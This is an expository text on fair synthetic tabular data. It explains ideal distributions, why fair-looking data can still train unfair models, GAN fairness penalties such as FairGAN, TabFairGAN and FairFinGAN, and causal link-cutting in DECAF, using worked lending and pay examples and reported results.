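### Data on which the best model is already fair

Another approach puts the fairness condition on the models that people will train. Sharma and colleagues call a distribution "ideal" if the best classifier on it is exactly fair, whatever cost is assigned to each kind of mistake. For example, one lender may lose five times as much on a default as on turning away a good customer, while another loses only twice as much, so the two will set different cutoffs. On an ideal distribution, both would treat the groups equally even if they only tried to minimize their own losses.

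The definition covers one prediction task and only the best classifier for each set of costs, because demanding fairness from every model on several tasks leads to impossibility results. It also assumes that the classifier can use the protected attribute.

For a single feature that follows a normal distribution, being ideal for equal opportunity comes down to three quantities. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of a credit score among people who repay, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same among people who default. The distribution is ideal if and only if both groups have the same values of

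(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ₁, σ₁ / σ₀, and the ratio of repayers to defaulters

The best cutoffs for two groups can satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity together even when the groups' scores are distributed differently. Suppose half of each group repays. Men who repay have an average score of 600 and men who default average 500, with a standard deviation of 50 for both. For women the averages are 560 and 480, with a standard deviation of 40. The difference between the means is two standard deviations in each group. If approving a defaulter costs the lender as much as rejecting a repayer, the best cutoffs are 550 for men and 520 for women, and each approves 84% of repayers and 16% of defaulters. If the lender used 550 for everyone, it would approve 84% of the men who repay but only 60% of the women who do. Separate cutoffs require the lender to use sex, however, and Calmon and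 colleagues note that a model that uses a protected attribute may count as disparate treatment, the legal term for using it explicitly in a decision.

The 1,000-person table fails the third condition because the ratio of high to low incomes is 150 to 350 for men and 55 to 445 for women. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing equalises these ratios, and Sharma and colleagues present their method as a second stage that adjusts the features.

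Finding the nearest ideal distribution is hard in general because the constraint applies to the best classifier under every weighting of classification errors, and for most data no simple equation expresses this. Normal distributions give such equations, but the problem is still not convex because the constraints involve ratios of the quantities being optimised. A search can therefore stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

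Sharma and colleagues simplify the problem of finding the closest fair dataset in two ways. If they change only the disadvantaged group's features, the problem becomes convex. If they change both groups and there is a single feature, they can try many values for the ratio between the groups' standard deviations and solve the rest exactly for each one. In one of their simulations, changing only the disadvantaged group reduced unfairness but moved the data far from the original, while changing both groups gave perfect fairness and moved the data much less.

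These simulations measure accuracy on the altered data. Sharma and colleagues prove that a classifier's error rate on the real data differs from its error rate on the altered data by at most √(2 × KL divergence), with the divergence in natural-logarithm units. This guarantee is weak, since it allows a difference of about 25 percentage points for the 20.5% version of the 1,000-person table, where only 9.5% of the outcomes changed. Their experiments on real data used a language model's internal representations of text, so they did not test how well the normal-distribution assumption fits tables of personal records.

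### What "statistically faithful" can mean

A dataset corrected for historical bias differs from the real distribution on purpose, so it cannot be faithful in the ordinary sense. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, study a different kind of fairness, in which synthetic records are equally useful for every group. An exact copy of the real distribution meets this standard. A vendor that promises data both "fair" and "faithful" may mean either kind of fairness.

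"Faithful" also cannot mean that everything except the bias has survived, which was the first promise of the method. In the university's table, dropping one link while keeping the others changed admission rates inside both departments. Tiwald and colleagues found that nearly all the other correlations in Adult stayed the same, but correlations between pairs of columns do not reveal changes of this kind.

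A publisher can truthfully claim only that certain named statistics match the real data and that the rest changed as little as possible by a stated measure of distance. In the 20.5% version of the 1,000-person table, the numbers of men, women and people with high incomes match the real data. An economist could use this version to estimate how common high incomes are, but not to measure the gap between men and women, because the gap has been removed.

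## Why data that looks fair can still train an unfair model

A publisher may truthfully state that men and women have favourable outcomes equally often in a corrected table. A model trained on that table can still favour men, because the real people it will make decisions about still differ by sex in their jobs, working hours and education.

### Shuffling the sex column

Suppose a lender has records of 100 men and 100 women. More of the men have permanent jobs, and people with permanent jobs repay more often.

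| Job | Men who repaid | Women who repaid | Rate for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 32 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Temporary | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 10% |
| Both | 34 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 34% and 16% |

The lender believes that discrimination kept women out of permanent jobs, so it treats job type as a proxy for sex and wants demographic parity.

The generator creates a synthetic table that reproduces the other columns but assigns sex at random, as if the sex column had been shuffled. Half of the synthetic men and half of the synthetic women have permanent jobs, and 25% of each group repay, so there is no repayment gap between them. But people with permanent jobs still repay 40% of the time, and everyone else 10%. A model that approves applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is above 25% will approve everyone with a permanent job and nobody else. Among real applicants, that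 means 80% of the men and 20% of the women. A model trained on the original records would make the same decisions.

Testing the model on held-out synthetic rows would not reveal the problem, because the model approves half of the synthetic men and half of the synthetic women. *Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) gives an example with the same structure. A user sees that predictions are unrelated to the protected attribute, confidently deploys the model, and then finds substantial indirect discrimination on real data.

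*FairDiffuseVQVAE* draws the protected attribute from a uniform distribution when generating records and says the result satisfies demographic parity "by construction". Uniform draws make the groups equal in size, but demographic parity requires equal outcome rates, which follow only if the outcome doesn't depend on the attribute drawn. Even then, a model trained on these records can treat men and women differently, because real applicants still have jobs that reveal their sex.

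Deleting the sex column fails for the same reason. In *DECAF*, van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on synthetic versions of the Adult dataset and tested them on 2,000 real records. With one type of GAN, the gap between men and women in predicted high incomes was 18.9 percentage points. Removing the sex column before fitting the generator reduced the gap to 7.8 points but also lowered AUC from 0.80 to 0.74. With a weaker GAN, removing the column increased the gap from 8.9 points to 12.0.

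### Equalising the base rates

The lender could instead keep the sex column and reweigh the records, using Kamiran and Calders' formula. Women who repaid get a weight of 1.56 and women who defaulted get 0.89, while men who repaid get 0.74 and men who defaulted get 1.14. With these weights, both sexes have a base rate of 25%.

The weights also change the repayment rates by job type, to about 36% for permanent jobs and 14% for temporary ones. The first is still above the lender's 25% cutoff and the second still below it, so a model without sex as an input makes the same decisions as before. A model with sex as an input learns repayment rates of 30% for men and 54% for women in permanent jobs, and 7% and 16% in temporary ones. At the same cutoff, it too approves 80% of the men and 20% of the women.

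| Training table | Gap in repayment in the table | Gap in approvals, same table | Gap in approvals, real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 points | 60 points | 60 points |
| Sex shuffled | 0 | 0 | 60 points |
| Reweighed | 0 | 55 points | 60 points |

With other cutoffs, the reweighed table can greatly change the decisions. At 15%, the model that has sex as an input approves all the women and 80% of the men. At 38%, it approves only the women with permanent jobs, while the model without that input rejects everyone. Reweighing equalises the groups' average outcomes, but a lender's decisions depend on how many people in each group are above the cutoff.

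Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, call data "naively fair" if it satisfies a fairness definition but the predictions of models trained on it do not. Their example is resampling the disadvantaged group's favourable records until the groups' outcome rates match, which has much the same effect as reweighing.

Such corrections sometimes work well. Kamiran and Calders removed most of a decision tree's gap on Adult by resampling rows near the decision boundary, where small changes can reverse a prediction. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, had less success with ordinary reweighing. They reweighed privacy-protected synthetic versions of Adult and COMPAS, at two levels of privacy each, and tested the resulting classifiers on real people's records. The gap halved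 in one of the four cases and grew in the other three. On Adult at the looser privacy level, for example, it grew from 7.3 to 8.5 points. This is weak evidence against reweighing, because the classifiers were barely more accurate than always predicting the most common outcome.

### The part played by a model's errors

Even without a change in the population, a model's predictions can have a larger or smaller gap than its training data. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, derived the exact relationship:

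gap in predictions = gap in recorded outcomes + error bias

error bias = (FP − FN among men) − (FP − FN among women)

FP is the share of a group that the model wrongly approves, and FN is the share that it wrongly rejects. Each wrong approval raises the group's approval rate relative to its repayment rate, and each wrong rejection lowers it. On the lender's original records, the model approves 48 men who default and rejects 2 who repay. It approves 12 women who default and rejects 8 who repay. The error bias is (48 − 2) − (12 − 8) = 42 points. Adding the 18-point gap in repayment gives the 60-point gap in approvals.

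A perfect model has the same gap as its data. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) points out that other models can have a large gap with a low error rate, or no gap with a high one. In *FairFinGAN*, a decision tree on uncorrected Adult data had the same 19.9-point gap as the data, but a neural network had a gap of only 2.4 points. The network was nearly fair mainly because it had learned little. It was right 77% of the time, and never predicting a high income would have been right 75% of the time.

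Zhang and colleagues turned their equation into a guarantee for the whole population. If M is the gap in a model's predictions across the population, G the gap in its training data and B its error bias, then

P(|M| ≤ |G + B| + t) ≥ 1 − δ(t)

Here t is an allowance for sampling error. The probability that the error exceeds t, δ(t), falls as the sample grows and rises with the variety of models the learner can choose from. The guarantee covers a corrected dataset only if the correction changed nothing except the outcome column. If it changed the features, the training data describes a different population from the one the model will be used on. The shuffled table doesn't meet this condition because the lender changed the sex column.

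Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simplified model of Adult. They treated the model as the true population so that they could measure the real gap, which was 13 points. They drew 100 training sets at each of three sizes and relabelled outcomes until the gap in the data was at most 0.4 points. Decision trees trained on these sets still had a gap of 6 to 7 points in their predictions. Randomly reversing some predictions to balance the trees' errors reduced that gap to about 1.5 points. A second method, which alters features instead of outcomes, brought the gap in the data to at most 0.1 points, but the gap in predictions was 9 to 11 points even after they balanced the errors. That gap was no smaller with 10,000 records than with 500.

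### Distributional fairness

Whether a dataset is fair depends on the people the model will be used on. Van Breugel and colleagues include this in their definition of distributional fairness. Let P′ be the distribution of the synthetic data and P the distribution used to evaluate the model. P′ is fair with respect to P, under a chosen criterion such as demographic parity, if and only if the best predictor trained on P′ meets that criterion when evaluated on P.

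The definition uses the best predictor because a publisher cannot rely on users to care about anything except performance. If the data is fair in this sense, users who pursue only accuracy on the synthetic data will end up with a fair model. Sharma and colleagues also judge a dataset by its best classifier, but they require their "ideal" distributions to be fair only when P and P′ are the same.

The requirement is too easy to meet if P is not specified. If P is the synthetic distribution, anyone can make a table satisfy demographic parity by randomising the protected attribute, as the lender did. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore usually set P to the original, biased distribution, because real applicants will still come from it.

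The lender's shuffled table fails this test on its current applicants, but it would pass in a town where men and women had permanent jobs equally often. To pass on the current applicants, the table must show the same repayment rate, 25%, for both types of job. Job type then doesn't help a model trained on the table predict repayment, so treating it as a proxy means losing the lender's only useful predictor. Generators that cut causal links can produce such a table.

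A model trained on a fair table can also become unfair when it is used on a new population. Suppose the lender's records include savings, which are unrelated to sex among its current applicants. A corrected table could let repayment depend on savings without favoring either sex. If the lender then opened a branch in a region where men had more savings than women, a model trained on the table would approve more men there. Van Breugel and van der Schaar note that a data publisher does not always know where models trained on its data will be used.

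### Conditions for a guarantee

Even when P is the right population, the definition guarantees only that the best predictor is fair. Van Breugel and colleagues assume that the user trains a model flexible enough to represent any relationship and has enough synthetic data to find that predictor.

A user can get an unfair model from fair data by dropping a relevant column or training on too few rows. Suppose repayment in the corrected table depends only on savings, and people with savings are more likely to have permanent jobs. The best model uses savings and ignores job type. But if the user drops the savings column, job type becomes the best available substitute, and the model approves more men if men are more likely to have permanent jobs. Too few rows can cause a similar problem, because job type may be related to repayment by chance in a small table.

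Krchova and colleagues' method changes the outcomes that a trained generator assigns to the disadvantaged group. They say the generator must preserve the real distribution, and the downstream model must predict the outcome about as well as the generator does. A user can check the first requirement by comparing each group's outcome rates in the real data and the uncorrected synthetic data. The second requires a strong predictive model, so a simple one chosen for speed or ease of explanation may still be unfair when trained on the corrected data.

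### Results on real records

Researchers had evidence of the problem soon after they began building generators designed to produce fair data. Van Breugel and colleagues tested an early one, FairGAN. A neural network trained on its synthetic version of Adult still had a gap of 9.7 points on real records, compared with 18.0 points for one trained on the real data.

*Fair Synthetic Data Does not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* (Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues, 2022) examined TabFairGAN, which penalises unfairness while the generator trains. The synthetic data came close to demographic parity, yet classifiers trained on it could still be unfair on real data. This mismatch occurred at most penalty strengths. It disappeared when the penalty was too weak to make the data fair, and when it was so strong that the model predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

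In *Synthetic Data*, a 2022 report from the Alan Turing Institute, Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues wrote that fairness does not carry over from synthetic data to the models trained on it, as privacy does. If a generator protects the privacy of the people in its training data, models trained on its output protect it too. Fairness, however, depends on the features of the people being judged. The researchers said that how to define fair synthetic data in general, and whether models trained on it would be fair, was an open problem. They said an organisation that hoped to make one fair dataset for all its models would need progress on this problem.

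There has been progress on demographic parity. Krchova and colleagues, who work for the synthetic-data company MOSTLY AI, tested four types of model on real records that they had kept out of training. They averaged the demographic parity gap over 101 cutoffs, so a favourable choice of cutoff could not produce the result. On Adult, the gap fell from 19–20 points with the original training data to 1–2 points with the corrected synthetic data. On a Dutch census dataset, where the outcome is having a prestigious occupation, it fell from about 29 points to 1–2. AUC fell by 0.04 to 0.06. These figures cover two large datasets with sex as the only protected attribute.

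Papers still define fair data differently. *FairFinGAN* defines it as parity between the protected attribute and the outcome within the dataset, although it also compares classifiers trained on that data. Golob and colleagues report every fairness result as a gap in predictions for real people, so a generator can't score well just because its synthetic population is fairer than the real one.

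## Training a generator with a fairness penalty

The methods that calculate the nearest fair table suit tables with a few coarse columns. For wider tables, researchers have often trained a neural network to generate rows. Its loss, the number that training reduces, rises when the rows look unrealistic, and an added fairness penalty raises it when they are unfair. Most of these generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs).

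### How a GAN learns

A GAN's generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into a row. Its second network, the discriminator, D, takes a row and outputs the probability that it is real. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of real rows and generate a batch of the same size.
2. Adjust D so that it gives higher probabilities to the real rows and lower ones to the generated rows.
3. Generate another batch and adjust G so that D gives its rows higher probabilities.

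Xu and Zhang (2018), in *FairGAN*, state the objective as

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real rows and the second is over generated ones. If D gives every real row 0.9 and every generated row 0.2, the total is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. If D can't distinguish real rows from generated ones, its best output is 0.5 for every row, and the total is −1.39. This is the lowest total G can reach against the best possible D, and G reaches it only when its distribution matches the real one.

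The third step calculates how a small change to each row would alter D's output, but a category such as "married" cannot change by a small amount. FairGAN avoids this problem by generating a numerical code, which another network decodes into a row. Later designs output a number for each category, close to 1 for the chosen category and close to 0 for the rest.

### FairGAN's second discriminator

FairGAN's generator receives a sex along with the random numbers and produces the features x and the outcome y. The first discriminator, D₁, sees the whole row, including the sex s, and predicts whether it is real. The second, D₂, sees generated rows without the sex column and predicts each person's sex. The objective combines them:

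min over G, max over D₁ and D₂: V₁ + λV₂

V₁ = E[log D₁(x, y, s)] over real rows + E[log(1 − D₁(x, y, s))] over generated rows

V₂ = E[log D₂(x, y)] over generated men + E[log(1 − D₂(x, y))] over generated women

V₁ is the ordinary GAN objective and rewards realism. V₂ is lowest when D₂ can predict sex no better than chance, which requires generated men and women to have the same joint distribution of features and outcomes. This condition is stronger than equal outcome rates, because jobs and working hours must not reveal sex either. λ sets the weight of V₂.

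Xu and Zhang showed that, with the best possible discriminators, the generator minimises the distance between real and generated data plus λ times the distance between generated men and generated women. If men and women differ in the real data, the two distances cannot both be zero, so training ends in a compromise between them.

Xu and Zhang generated five versions of the Adult dataset with λ = 1, trained classifiers on them without the sex column and tested the classifiers on real records. A linear classifier trained on real data was 84.7% accurate, with a gap of 17.8 percentage points between the shares of men and women it predicted to have high incomes. When trained on FairGAN's data, it was 82.2% accurate, with a 4.6-point gap. A generator that assigned sex at random produced data with almost no gap, but the classifier trained on that data had a 15.8-point gap on real people. FairGAN's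 features still contained some information about sex. A classifier predicting sex from them had an average error of 39%, compared with 15% on real data and 50% for guessing.

Later tests, including work by van Breugel and colleagues, found larger gaps. In *FairGAN+* (2019), Xu, Yuan and colleagues measured a gap of 9.0 points with logistic regression. Training on FairGAN's data also widened the difference in true positive rates from 10.2 points to 14.7.

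FairGAN+ adds a classifier to the training loop, along with a third discriminator that predicts sex from the classifier's output. The built-in classifier had a gap between the sexes of only 1.4 points at 81.8% accuracy. In a second version, the third discriminator also receives the true outcome, which lets it enforce equalized odds. This version reduced the difference in true positive rates to 3.1 points. These results apply only to the built-in classifier, not to other models trained on the synthetic data.

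*Fairness GAN* (2018), a parallel design for images and other media, can also target equal opportunity by applying its fairness loss only to generated records with a favourable outcome.

### TabFairGAN's two phases

Rajabi and Garibay (2021), in *TabFairGAN*, replaced the second discriminator with a formula. They used a Wasserstein GAN, in which a "critic" gives each row a realism score instead of a probability. This makes training more stable. On Adult, the generator first trained for realism alone, for 170 passes through the data (epochs). It then trained for 30 more with this loss:

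loss = −(average critic score) + λ × (men's rate − women's rate)

The rates are the shares of men and women with high incomes in a batch of generated rows. If 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes and λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.095. The penalty is zero when the rates match, but it can also go negative because the formula has no absolute value. With 20% of men and 30% of women on high incomes, it is −0.05. The loss keeps falling as this reversed gap widens, and only the critic's score limits the widening.

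Rajabi and Garibay tested decision trees trained on the synthetic data. The figures are averages of five runs, with gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Gap in real data | Gap in synthetic data | Tree's gap on real records | Tree's accuracy, trained on real and on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 19.5 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 81.6% and 77.3% |
| Bank marketing, age | 12.6 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 87.9% and 85.4% |
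| COMPAS, race | 25.8 | 0.9 | 20.8 | 90.3% and 86.0% |
| Law school, race | 30.2 | 2.4 | 15.3 | 85.4% and 84.7% |

The penalty almost eliminated the gap in every synthetic dataset, but the trees still had large gaps on real people. The COMPAS outcome here is the risk score the tool gave each defendant. The defendant's level of supervision has a correlation of 0.76 with that score, and Rajabi and Garibay blame such proxies for the remaining gap. The penalty depends only on race and the outcome, so it can reach zero while supervision level still predicts the score.

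The results also varied widely around these averages from run to run. The gap in the synthetic COMPAS data had a standard deviation of 10 points, so individual datasets could substantially favour either group.

### Tiwald and colleagues' constrained generator

Also in 2021, Tiwald and colleagues added a parity penalty to an existing neural generator. The generator's loss is a weighted sum of an accuracy term and a fairness term proportional to the deviation from parity. They generated 50 synthetic versions of Adult, trained a logistic regression on each and tested it on real records kept out of training.

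| Training data | Accuracy | AUC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.5% | 0.912 | 0.670 |
| Synthetic | 84.1% | 0.883 | 0.598 |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted high earners who are high earners with the share of real high earners that the model finds. It fell much more than accuracy, which suggests that the model became noticeably worse at identifying high earners. Accuracy barely shows this because three-quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes. The model's score distributions for men and women largely overlapped, but Tiwald and colleagues showed this in a chart and gave no figure for the remaining gap.

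They also tested a proxy by adding a column that was 1 for 90% of women and 10% of men. In the synthetic data, the column stayed correlated with sex but lost most of its correlation with income. This was an easy case because the column predicted income only through sex. Supervision level in COMPAS is harder because it can predict the risk score even among defendants of the same race.

Tiwald and colleagues warn against using separate penalties for sex and race. Men and women could then match overall, as could the racial groups, while one combination, such as Black women, remained far behind. They instead compared all four combinations of sex and race, which greatly reduced the differences but did not remove them.

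### FairFinGAN's classifier in the loop

*FairFinGAN* (2026) keeps TabFairGAN's two phases but measures unfairness in a separate network's predictions. This small neural network learns to predict the outcome from real data before the generator starts training, and then stays fixed. The generator trains for 150 epochs on realism alone. For another 50 epochs, the network predicts an outcome for each generated row, and the generator's loss also includes 0.5 times the unfairness of those predictions.

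The demographic-parity version of the penalty uses the absolute difference between the groups' average predictions. The equalized-odds version calculates this difference separately for rows with favourable and unfavourable generated outcomes, then adds the two. Both act on the network's predictions and not directly on the outcome column, so the gap in that column can remain. On Adult, the gap between the sexes in the outcome column was 19.9 points in the original data, 13.7 with the demographic-parity version and still 19.9 with the equalized-odds version.

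The experiments cover five datasets: Adult, credit card defaults, credit scoring, the Dutch census and German credit. They range from 1,000 to 60,420 records. These are some of the results for the parity version, with the figures for the original data first:

| Dataset, protected attribute and model | Gap in predictions, points | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex, decision tree | 19.9 → 13.2 | 80.9% → 77.1% | 74.9% → 69.8% |
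| Credit card, sex, decision tree | 3.8 → 3.7 | 72.5% → 79.5% | 61.3% → 70.4% |
| Dutch census, sex, logistic regression | 32.7 → 12.0 | 81.6% → 75.7% | 81.5% → 75.6% |
| Dutch census, sex, nearest neighbours | 32.5 → 0.2 | 82.4% → 49.3% | 82.3% → 49.3% |
| Credit scoring, age, logistic regression | 8.1 → 0.4 | 99.6% → 94.0% | 98.9% → 50.4% |
| German credit, sex, logistic regression | 4.5 → 0.0 | 72.1% → 73.5% | 60.2% → 50.0% |

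Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on favourable and unfavourable outcomes, so a model that gives everyone the same answer gets 50%. The three smallest gaps all come from models at about that level. The nearest-neighbours model, which classifies each person by the most similar training records, did no better than chance on the Dutch census. The credit-scoring model reached parity by giving nearly everyone the same prediction, although its ordinary accuracy was 94%.

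Models trained on data from the equalized-odds version were more accurate on the Dutch census than models trained on the original data. With nearest neighbours, for example, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.6%. *FairFinGAN* describes five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of a dataset after training on the other four, but it describes no separate test set of real records. Models seldom learn more about real people from synthetic data than from the original, so the test records were probably synthetic as well. If so, the gaps in the table may not hold for real applicants.

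On the Adult dataset, with race as the protected attribute, FairFinGAN reversed the original 10-point gap in the outcome column and widened it to 65 points. TabFairGAN also reversed the gap, to 75 points. TabFairGAN's penalty lacks an absolute value, which could explain its reversal but not FairFinGAN's, whose penalty has one. FairFinGAN's equalized-odds version instead reduced the gap to 0.4 points.

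### Choosing the weight

A penalty weight sets the trade-off between narrowing the gap and satisfying the critic, but it does not specify how large a gap may remain. With TabFairGAN's loss and λ = 0.5, narrowing the gap by one percentage point reduces the penalty term by 0.005, so the total loss falls only if the average critic score drops by less than that. The scale of the critic's scores depends on the dataset, so a weight that works on one may be far too weak or too strong on another. Rajabi and Garibay used 0.5 for Adult, 0.75 for the bank data, 2.2 for COMPAS and 2.5 for the law school data. *FairFinGAN* used 0.5 throughout, which may be one reason its results vary so much.

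The analyst has to try several weights. Rajabi and Garibay tested 14, from 0.05 to 0.7, with five runs each, so they trained 70 generators. As the weight rose, the gap in the synthetic data fell sharply and the decision tree lost slightly more accuracy. But models trained on fair-looking data can still be unfair, so the analyst should compare weights by the accuracy and gap of downstream models on real validation records, and keep other real records for the final test. Each weight needs several runs because the results vary so much by chance.

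The weight, the fairness criterion and the protected attribute all shape the generator during training, so changing any of them requires retraining. An analyst can save time by keeping a copy of the generator from the end of the first phase and repeating only the second, which is 30 of the 200 epochs for TabFairGAN on Adult. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* reports that fairness penalties during training reduced quality for negligible gains in fairness, and instead controls the protected attribute when sampling.

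### Common training failures

Adding a penalty can make training fail. In *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data*, Sarmin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) combined a parity penalty with a privacy penalty, and at first the loss grew too large for the computer to represent. One cause was that the parity penalty divides by the number of people from each group in the batch, which can be zero. In the bank data, only about 3% of people are in the younger group. About one in 2,400 random batches of 256 would include none of them, and training for 200 epochs takes about 28,000 batches. A typical batch would include about eight, so one favourable outcome would change the group's rate by around 13 percentage points.

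Sarmin and colleagues limited the size of each update, added a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero and normalised the inputs to the generator's layers. They also delayed the penalties by a few epochs because applying them from the start had produced fair but unrealistic rows.

GANs can also lose rare categories. *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Kenfack, Arapov and colleagues, 2021) found that GANs can learn some groups better than others and then generate the groups unevenly. The absence of a rare category gives the discriminator little help in recognising generated data, so training does little to make the generator include it. A parity penalty doesn't help, because it depends only on each group's overall rate, not on which members of the group are missing. *FairX* (Sikder, Ramachandranpillai and colleagues, 2024) scored TabFairGAN's synthetic version of the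 Adult dataset at least 0.91 out of 1 for realism but only about 0.5 for covering the variety in the real data.

One remedy is to tell the generator which group or category to produce. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe how CTGAN, a widely used GAN for tables, does this during training so that rare categories appear often enough for the model to learn them. The analyst should still compare how often each category appears in the real and synthetic data, separately for each protected group.

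Sikder and colleagues also found that a penalty can work for one attribute and fail for another. On Adult, TabFairGAN raised the ratio between the sexes' rates of favourable predictions from 0.32 to 0.69, but the ratio for race fell from 0.19 to 0.026. A generator can also lose the information that makes its data useful. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.501 on real test data for models trained on TabFairGAN's output, compared with 0.677 for models trained on real data.

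### When a penalty is the right method

A penalty requires less prior knowledge than a causal method. The analyst has to specify the protected attribute, a fairness measure that training can optimise, and usually the outcome column, but doesn't need a causal graph. A GAN can also handle many numerical and categorical columns together. A penalty is therefore a reasonable choice for an organisation that has tens of thousands of records, wants demographic parity for one attribute, and has the computing resources to train the generator repeatedly. TabFairGAN's penalty does not cover other columns that models may later predict, though some penalties don't require a target column.

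An overall parity penalty is unsuitable when part of the gap is legitimate. In the university example, it would count the whole 20-point difference in admissions as bias, even if department is a legitimate explanation. Calculating the penalty within each department would avoid this, but small departments would have few people in each batch. A method that cuts specific causal links is a better choice if the analyst has a credible causal graph.

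Simpler methods may also be enough. A lender with 1,000 records and one model to train can relabel or reweigh the real rows and avoid the instability of a GAN. In Sikder and colleagues' tests on Adult, adjusting the cutoffs of a trained model brought the ratio between the sexes to 0.95 with 86% accuracy, compared with 0.69 and 84% for TabFairGAN, but TabFairGAN came closer to equalized odds. Organisations that need synthetic data could also consider diffusion models, which Abdel-Azim and colleagues report can outperform GANs on common tests of usefulness.

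## Cutting causal links inside a generator

A causal generator builds each record column by column, following a causal graph of which columns influence which. The analyst can cut some of those links before generating the data. This can remove one part of a gap and leave the rest, unlike an overall parity penalty.

### Three routes from sex to pay

Suppose an employer has a table of sex, occupation, experience and pay, and half the staff are women. An analyst draws a causal graph with three routes from sex to pay:

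- sex → pay, because managers pay women less than men with the same job and experience;
- sex → occupation → pay, because managers steered women away from technical jobs, which pay more;
- sex → experience → pay, because the women have worked fewer years on average.

The first route is a direct effect of sex on pay. The analyst treats occupation as a proxy for sex and experience as a legitimate reason for higher pay, though another analyst might classify them differently.

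Say that everyone has at least a 10% chance of high pay. Being a man adds 10 points, a technical job adds 20 and ten years' experience adds 30. Technical jobs employ 60% of the men and 20% of the women, and 70% of the men and 50% of the women have ten years' experience. Then 53% of men and 29% of women have high pay, and the gap splits exactly:

| Route | Calculation | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
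| Direct | 10 | 10 points |
| Through occupation | 20 × (0.6 − 0.2) | 8 points |
| Through experience | 30 × (0.7 − 0.5) | 6 points |

*FairCauseSyn* (Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) also counts a "spurious" effect, which comes from a factor linked to the protected attribute but not caused by it. For instance, if the employer only recently began hiring women, the women there may be younger than the men, and age may affect pay.

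### How DECAF removes an arrow

Van Breugel and colleagues built DECAF, whose name comes from "debiasing causal fairness", as a GAN with a separate small generator for each column. The analyst supplies the causal graph, and the method then has four steps:

1. Each column's generator receives the values of that column's parents (the columns with arrows pointing to it) and a random number, and outputs a value.
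2. The generators run in causal order: first sex, then occupation and experience, then pay.
3. A discriminator compares complete rows with real ones, and training adjusts all the generators to make the rows more realistic. Every arrow stays in place during training.
4. To produce corrected data, the analyst lists the arrows to cut. The generators run in the same order, but at each cut arrow the receiving generator gets a substitute value in place of the row's own.

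Suppose the analyst cuts the links sex → pay and occupation → pay. For a woman in a non-technical job with ten years' experience, the pay generator receives her true experience, but a sex and an occupation drawn at random from the whole table. If the draw gives "man" and "technical", her chance of high pay is 70% instead of 40%. Her row still describes a woman in a non-technical job, because only the pay generator receives the substitutes.

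The choice of substitute affects the overall share of high pay. In this example, random draws keep it at 41%. If the analyst cut only sex → pay and always substituted "man", it would rise to 46%. The analyst faces the same choice between keeping the totals and raising the women's rate when calculating the nearest fair table.

Cutting a causal link doesn't change the trained generators, so one DECAF model can produce data for several fairness criteria. A GAN with a fairness penalty needs more training for each criterion.

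### Which arrows to cut

An analyst who wants demographic parity has to cut arrows that enter pay. Cutting the three arrows that leave sex would have much the same effect as shuffling the lender's sex column. The synthetic table would look fair, but models trained on it would still favour real men.

Van Breugel and colleagues give a rule that takes the real population into account, in line with their definition of distributional fairness. It uses the outcome's Markov boundary, which consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once a model has these columns, no other column improves its prediction. Let A be the protected attribute and B any column that is still in the outcome's Markov boundary after the cuts. The corrected data is fair if, in the original graph,

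- for demographic parity, every B is unrelated to A;
- for conditional fairness, every B is unrelated to A among people alike on the accepted features R.

The analyst meets the condition by removing the outcome's links with every column that fails it. A weaker setting, fairness through unawareness, removes only the direct effect. In the pay example, the settings give these results:

| Setting | Arrows into pay that are cut | Men with high pay | Women with high pay |
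|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 53% | 29% |
| Unawareness | Sex | 48% | 34% |
| Conditional fairness | Sex, occupation | 44% | 38% |
| Demographic parity | Sex, occupation, experience | 41% | 41% |

Under conditional fairness, the remaining six points all come from experience. The gap in a model's decisions can be larger. For example, a model that selects everyone with a better-than-even chance of high pay would select 70% of the men and 50% of the women, because those are the shares with ten years' experience.

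Under demographic parity, pay no longer depends on any other column in the table, so no model trained on this data can predict pay better than guessing. Real tables usually have a few useful columns unrelated to sex, so models trained on them rarely lose all ability to predict pay.

Conditional fairness can require removing a causal link that demographic parity allows. Suppose age is unrelated to sex but affects both experience and pay. Under demographic parity, age → pay can stay. But if women take longer to build up ten years' experience, the women who have it are older on average than the men who do. Age then helps predict sex among people with equal experience, so conditional fairness also requires removing age → pay, unless the analyst accepts age as legitimate too.

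### Results on the Adult dataset

Van Breugel and colleagues' tests on real records gave these averages over ten runs:

| Training data | AUC | Gap in predicted high incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.807 | 18.0 points |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 3.9 points |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.1 points |

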